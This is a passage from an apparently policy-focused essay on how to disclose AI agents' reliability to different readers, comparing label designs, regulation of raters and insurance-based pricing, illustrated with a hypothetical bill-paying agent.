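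A misreading can affect more firms when fewer reading programs are in use. If 10,000 firms are spread evenly over ten programs and one program misreads a field, 1,000 firms get a wrong verdict, compared with all 10,000 if they share a single program. Developers would also have only that one program to fool, and could try out wordings on their own copy until their agent passed, much as bankers used the rating agencies' software. In the mock shop, the models' choices sometimes concentrated on a few products, and some brands never sold.

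Two programs that run on the same model may agree only because they share a mistake, like the bill agent and its checker. Programs should agree, though, when they apply a firm's own rule to the same fixed fields. The risk comes from anything else they share, such as a default limit that nobody chose or a language model that misreads the same sentence for everyone.

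## Combining a summary with the full record

Many people won't have a program that reads disclosures for them, and many who do will never change its default settings. A common compromise is to put a short verdict above a structured disclosure. For example, a household sees that its bill-paying agent has passed, and anyone who wants to know why can open the full record below it.

Readers who face unusual risks can use the full record to judge an agent for themselves instead of relying on the summary rating. The record can also help people who never read it, if experts use it to check the rating and expose a careless rater.

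Few people are likely to use the record for their own decisions, because the detailed nursing-home measures had little effect on families' choices. *Web-Based Public Reporting as a Decision-Making Tool for Consumers of Long-Term Care*, a review of 40 report cards for care homes in the United States and the United Kingdom, notes that consumers often base their decision on only one report card. It also found that the report cards explained their data sources poorly, which would make it hard for even a determined family to check a rating.

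Catching a grade that is too generous takes far fewer readers. Suppose 100,000 customers see the bill agent's grade and 0.17% open the record, the same share as among the software shoppers who had started to check out. If each of those 170 readers has a 1% chance of noticing that the grade is too generous, the chance that at least one will notice is 82%. An agent with 1,000 customers would have one or two readers, and the chance would be about 2%. Specialised business agents would therefore get little scrutiny unless somebody, such as an insurer, had a reason to read the record. If the record leaves out the evidence behind the grade, nobody can check the grade.

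### Four designs

The table shows how four designs might report the bill agent. The grades are invented.

| Design | What a customer sees first | What the record adds | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark with a link | A logo and a QR code | Tester, current status, safe settings | US Cyber Trust Mark |
| Graded label | "Level 2 of 4" | What each level requires | Singapore's device labels |
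| Separate grades | Accuracy B, permissions D, record-keeping A | The results behind each grade | EU tyre labels |
| Floor with open data | "Meets the minimum", three errors in 1,000, £500 cap | Full test results | US refrigerator labels |

#### A mark that links to a record

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for internet-connected devices such as door locks and baby monitors. A device either qualifies for the logo or doesn't, and a QR code beside the logo leads to a public registry. Under the FCC's 2024 rules, the registry must show which lab tested the device, how to change its password, whether security updates are automatic and how long the manufacturer promises to provide them. Manufacturers can add a second page of technical details for researchers and business buyers.

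The link keeps the label current because the registry can show at once that a device has lost its certification, even though the labeled box may sit in a warehouse long afterward. The FCC decided against printing an expiry date, partly because Australian consumers in one study thought a device would stop working on that date.

However, the registry is a weak check on the mark. It names the lab but doesn't give the test results, and an accredited lab can belong to the manufacturer. The FCC also left out unpatched security flaws, partly to avoid helping attackers. To keep the page simple, it left out whether a device protects its security settings from unauthorised changes. An expert could use the registry to learn that a manufacturer had stopped supporting a device, but not to judge whether the device should have passed.

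Nobody knows yet how shoppers will use the mark, because no labelled products have reached them. The White House (2025) announced the launch in January 2025. The FCC paused the programme that June over the Chinese ties of its lead administrator, UL Solutions, which stepped down in December (Neenan, 2026). A non-profit, the ioXt Alliance, took over in April 2026 (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026). The commissioner in charge hopes labelled products will reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*, 2026).

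An industry coalition warned that the original proposal was too complex and costly, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FCC Proposes Overly Complex IoT Cybersecurity Labeling Program*. But the dispute over UL Solutions caused much of the delay, so the delay is not good evidence that layered labels are unworkable.

The FCC is still deciding how often manufacturers must renew the mark. It proposes every three years, while a committee of stakeholders recommended every five, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). Either interval would be too long for an AI agent whose developer replaces the model every few months.

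#### A graded label

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has given smart devices one of four security labels since 2020. At Levels 1 and 2, the manufacturer declares that it meets requirements such as avoiding shared default passwords and designing the product with security in mind. Level 3 adds an approved lab's analysis of the software, and at Level 4 the lab's testers also try to break in. Singapore requires a label on Wi-Fi routers, and Finland, Germany and South Korea recognise the scheme. This shows that governments and manufacturers can run a graded labelling scheme, but not that buyers of Level 4 devices suffer fewer attacks.

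The levels mostly describe how thoroughly someone has checked a device, much like the assurance levels in the Agent Reliability Profile, but passing a thorough check is still some evidence of safety. Suppose 20% of devices have a serious flaw, the manufacturers' declarations catch none of these flaws, and the break-in test catches 80%. About 5% of the devices that pass at Level 4 would then have a serious flaw, compared with 20% of those at Level 1.

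That reasoning works only for similar products. An agent that pays bills could earn Level 4 and still do far more damage than a Level 1 agent that only reads them. A customer would need to see an agent's permissions next to its level.

#### Separate grades

EU tyre labels rate fuel efficiency, grip on wet roads and noise separately, and give no overall grade. A driver in a rainy region can put grip first without knowing how it is tested. In England, the schools inspectorate Ofsted dropped its single overall grade for state schools in 2024. Its new report cards grade several areas separately and show whether a school has met a minimum standard for keeping children safe.

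An overall grade can hide differences between nursing homes. Under Medicare's formula, a home with five stars for inspections and three each for staffing and clinical care got five stars overall, and so did a home with three for inspections, four for staffing and five for clinical care. Medicare also publishes the three component ratings, but a family that looks only at the overall stars can't tell these homes apart. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2016), a report by the US government's audit office, gives a family choosing by the overall rating alone as one example of how the system can fall short. Separate grades show how these two homes differ, but each grade can still hide other differences, as the inspection stars did with complaint investigations.

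Separate grades take more effort to compare, and developers may quote only the good ones. The bill agent's developer would rather advertise the A for record-keeping than the D for permissions, so the scheme would need a rule that anyone who shows one grade must show them all. An overall grade may also return if a marketplace sorts agents by "trust", because it has to combine the grades somehow. Developers will then aim for a high position in its list.

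#### A floor with open data

American shoppers can see whether a refrigerator has earned the Energy Star mark, and they can use the mandatory label to compare its electricity use with that of other models that passed. Publishing the figures evidently didn't stop manufacturers from aiming for the threshold, since Houde still found models bunched just above it, although the bunching might have been worse without the figures.

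The Agent Reliability Profile has a similar structure, since an agent that fails a floor gets no Profile and one that passes has its results listed separately. A pass means only that the agent is not below a minimum, and each buyer decides how much better than the minimum it needs the agent to be. But buyers may rely on the pass alone. A firm that sends large payments might accept three errors in 1,000 because the agent "meets the minimum", even though the error rate is printed directly below.

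### Regulating the rater

All four designs need someone to award the mark or grade. A government could write the formula itself, but then one imperfect formula would apply to everyone. The European Union instead regulates the raters of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct. Regulation 2024/3005, which has applied since 2 July 2026, requires raters based in the EU to get authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority, with lighter temporary rules for small firms. Authorities may not interfere with the content of a rating or the method behind it.

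Raters must publish their methods, main assumptions and data sources. They must also state whether a rating describes the risks that environmental and social problems pose to the company, the company's effect on the world, or both. A rater that combines environmental, social and governance results in one rating must disclose the weight of each. The law also layers disclosure by entitling a rater's customers and the companies it rates to more detail than the general public.

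The regulation also limits conflicts of interest. A firm that issues ESG ratings can't also sell consulting, auditing or credit ratings, although a separate company in the same group can. The rating firm must also keep some other activities, such as investment services, apart from its rating work. Rated companies can still pay for their own ratings, so one of the incentives that affected credit ratings remains.

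These duties should help investors understand why ESG raters disagree, especially when one counts lobbying and another doesn't. They will probably help less with differences in measurement, which Berg and colleagues found to be the largest source of disagreement. Two raters can honestly describe how they judge labour practices and still reach opposite conclusions. The rules have applied for only five months, which is too short to show whether they improve ratings.

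A similar law for AI agents would make some current recommendations mandatory. For example, Hood advises agent raters to publish their methods, but nothing obliges them to. A company that scored agents and also sold security work to their developers would have to split the two businesses into separate companies. Customers might mistake a rater's official authorisation for official approval of its grades. The cost of compliance could also drive out small raters, including some of the more independent ones.

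### A summary backed by money

An insurer or guarantor gives its verdict as a price rather than a grade. It has a stronger reason than a rater to read the evidence carefully, because it has to pay if it is wrong, while a rater usually loses only some reputation.

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to build this into each job an agent does. Under its Agentic Risk Standard, a third party holds the agent's fee in escrow until an evaluator confirms that the agent has done the work. That is enough for a job such as making slides, where the customer risks little more than the fee.

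Holding the fee in escrow doesn't protect other money that a customer must hand over before anyone can check the result. For these jobs, an underwriter estimates the risk, quotes a premium and can require the agent's provider to put up collateral. If the agent fails in a way the policy covers, the customer is entitled to compensation up to the policy's limit, and the provider can lose the collateral. In one example, a customer wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The agent's fee is $2, the premium is 20 cents and the collateral is $1. A customer who declines the cover must sign to accept the full risk before going ahead.

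#### What a premium reveals

Hua and colleagues' simple pricing formula shows why a low premium doesn't always mean a safe agent:

Premium = q × (1 − c) × M × (1 + λ)

Here q is the underwriter's estimate of the probability of a loss, M is the money at risk and λ is an allowance for costs and profit. The share of the money that the provider covers with collateral, c, rises with the estimated risk along an S-shaped curve:

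c = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(q − m)))

The next table applies the formula to a $1,000 payment, with invented settings of s = 50, m = 10% and λ = 20%.

| Estimated probability of a loss | Collateral from the provider | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $18 | $23.57 |
| 10% | $500 | $60.00 |
| 20% | $993 | $1.61 |

The riskiest agent has by far the lowest premium, because its provider would bear almost the whole loss. A customer who compared only premiums would choose the wrong agent, so the collateral has to appear beside the premium.

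Premiums also separate good agents poorly if the underwriter makes mistakes. In the paper's model, the underwriter misses a share *fn* of real failures and raises a false alarm on a share *fp* of sound jobs, so its estimate is

q = p(1 − fn) + (1 − p)fp

where p is the true probability of a loss. Suppose the underwriter misses 10% of failures and raises false alarms on 1% of sound jobs. For an agent with a true failure rate of 0.3%, it would estimate 1.27%. For an agent ten times as safe, it would estimate 1.03%. The safer agent's premium would be only about a fifth lower.

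Hua and colleagues tested their standard in a simulation that did not try to match real loss rates, so nobody knows whether underwriters would price agents well. Underwriters also have a reason to refuse claims. Under the standard, an evaluator or arbiter decides whether a job has failed, and would need to be independent for the promise to pay claims to mean much.

#### Insurance on sale today

Insurers have begun to cover some of these risks. In April 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London introduced a policy, developed with the start-up Armilla, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Such a policy might pay out if wrong payments rose from three in 1,000 to 12, but might not cover the original three. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links insurance for agents to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. This link gives the company a financial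 reason to make the audit informative, although it also benefits from selling more policies.

Firms can't assume that their ordinary insurance covers an agent. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. From an exclusion, a firm can also infer at least that the insurer doesn't want to bear the risk at the current price.

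#### What a premium leaves out

Suppose a guarantor offers to refund a household for any money the bill agent sends to the wrong account. With 20 bills a month averaging £100 each, the household should expect to lose about £72 a year this way before any recovery. If banks recover half of that and the guarantor adds 25% for costs and profit, the guarantee would cost £45 a year. The household can add this to the agent's £100 price and compare the total with a rival's, which it couldn't do with a B grade.

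The £45 price reflects only the harm that the guarantor has promised to pay for. If the rent goes to the wrong account, the household may get the money back three weeks later but still have trouble with the landlord. The price also would not reflect the loss of private bank records or the harm to a small supplier who had to wait for its money. If the guarantee covered at most £500 per payment, and two agents made mistakes equally often and lost at least £500 each time, it would cost no more for an agent that could lose £5,000 at once than for one that could lose only £500. Customers need to see the limit and the exclusions together with the price.

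### One payment agent, four readers

Suppose the bill agent's developer offers it directly to households and to a bank that is considering it for 50,000 customers. A financial supervisor oversees the bank. A customer's shopping agent may also ask their bill agent to pay for a £300 washing machine.

All four readers should receive the same five facts: which version of the agent is running, that it can pay up to £500 without approval, that it sent three of 1,000 test payments to the wrong account, who tested it and when, and whether the test result is still valid. The developer could keep these facts in one signed record, and software could produce a suitable version for each reader. If the payment limit rises to £2,000, all four readers' versions change together. The table shows what else each reader would receive. The costs in it are invented.

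| Reader | What it receives besides the shared facts | Cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | How often to expect a wrong payment, and the guarantee's price and limit | £45 a year for the guarantee | The consumer ignores the screen or misunderstands what the guarantee covers |
| Bank | The full disclosure, test logs and a chance to test the agent in its own systems | £30,000 for a test, or 60p per customer | The bank finds a problem and fixes only its own version |
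| Supervisor | The same form from every bank, incident reports and the name of the underlying model | £100,000 a year across 20 banks | Staff lack the time to read the forms, or customers take supervision for approval |
| Shopping agent | Signed fields for the cap, assurance level and guarantee limit | Less than a penny per check, plus the cost of running the registry | The registry is offline, or a signed field is false |

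The consumer needs the facts on the screen where they switch on payments. That screen could show the £500 limit, how often to expect a wrong payment, and the £45 guarantee. It has to include the most important bad news. If the screen read "the agent asks before large payments" and only the full record defined "large" as more than £500, the summary would mislead people even though the record was accurate.

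The bank has a reason to pay for better evidence. It makes 12 million payments a year, so an error rate of three in 1,000 would mean 36,000 wrong payments. But with only three errors in the test, the true number could plausibly be from about 7,000 to 105,000. If the bank tests the agent on 10,000 invoices in its own systems and finds 30 errors, the range narrows to roughly 24,000 to 51,000. This test costs £30,000, which a single household could never justify, but the bank's decision on whether to offer the agent at all may depend on the result.

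**The supervisor** needs to compare banks, and the common form lets it see how many depend on the same model. Hsu and colleagues give supervisory analysis as one reason for making the Agent Reliability Profile machine-readable. A yearly form would not reveal a sudden rise in wrong payments, so the supervisor also needs banks to report serious incidents quickly. It doesn't need every customer's invoices unless it is investigating one of those incidents.

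The shopping agent can check within a second that £300 is below the cap and that the result is still valid, without needing the bank's logs. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which Hua and colleagues discuss as a possible companion to their standard, already uses signed credentials to divide information in this way. The payment network sees only the payment details, and the shop sees only the purchase details. A similar credential could carry the bill agent's test results. If the registry is offline, the shopping agent could ask its user to approve the payment, which takes the user a little time but avoids relying on an old result.

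When all four readers rely on one record, a false entry reaches all of them. If the developer had deleted seven errors from the log, the consumer's screen, the supervisor's form and the shopping agent's signed fields would all show the lower error count. The bank is the most likely to notice, because it runs its own test. It could keep the discrepancy to itself and use it to negotiate a discount, so the supervisor might require it to report any large difference between its results and the record to whoever maintains the record. The other readers would then benefit from the bank's test without paying for it.
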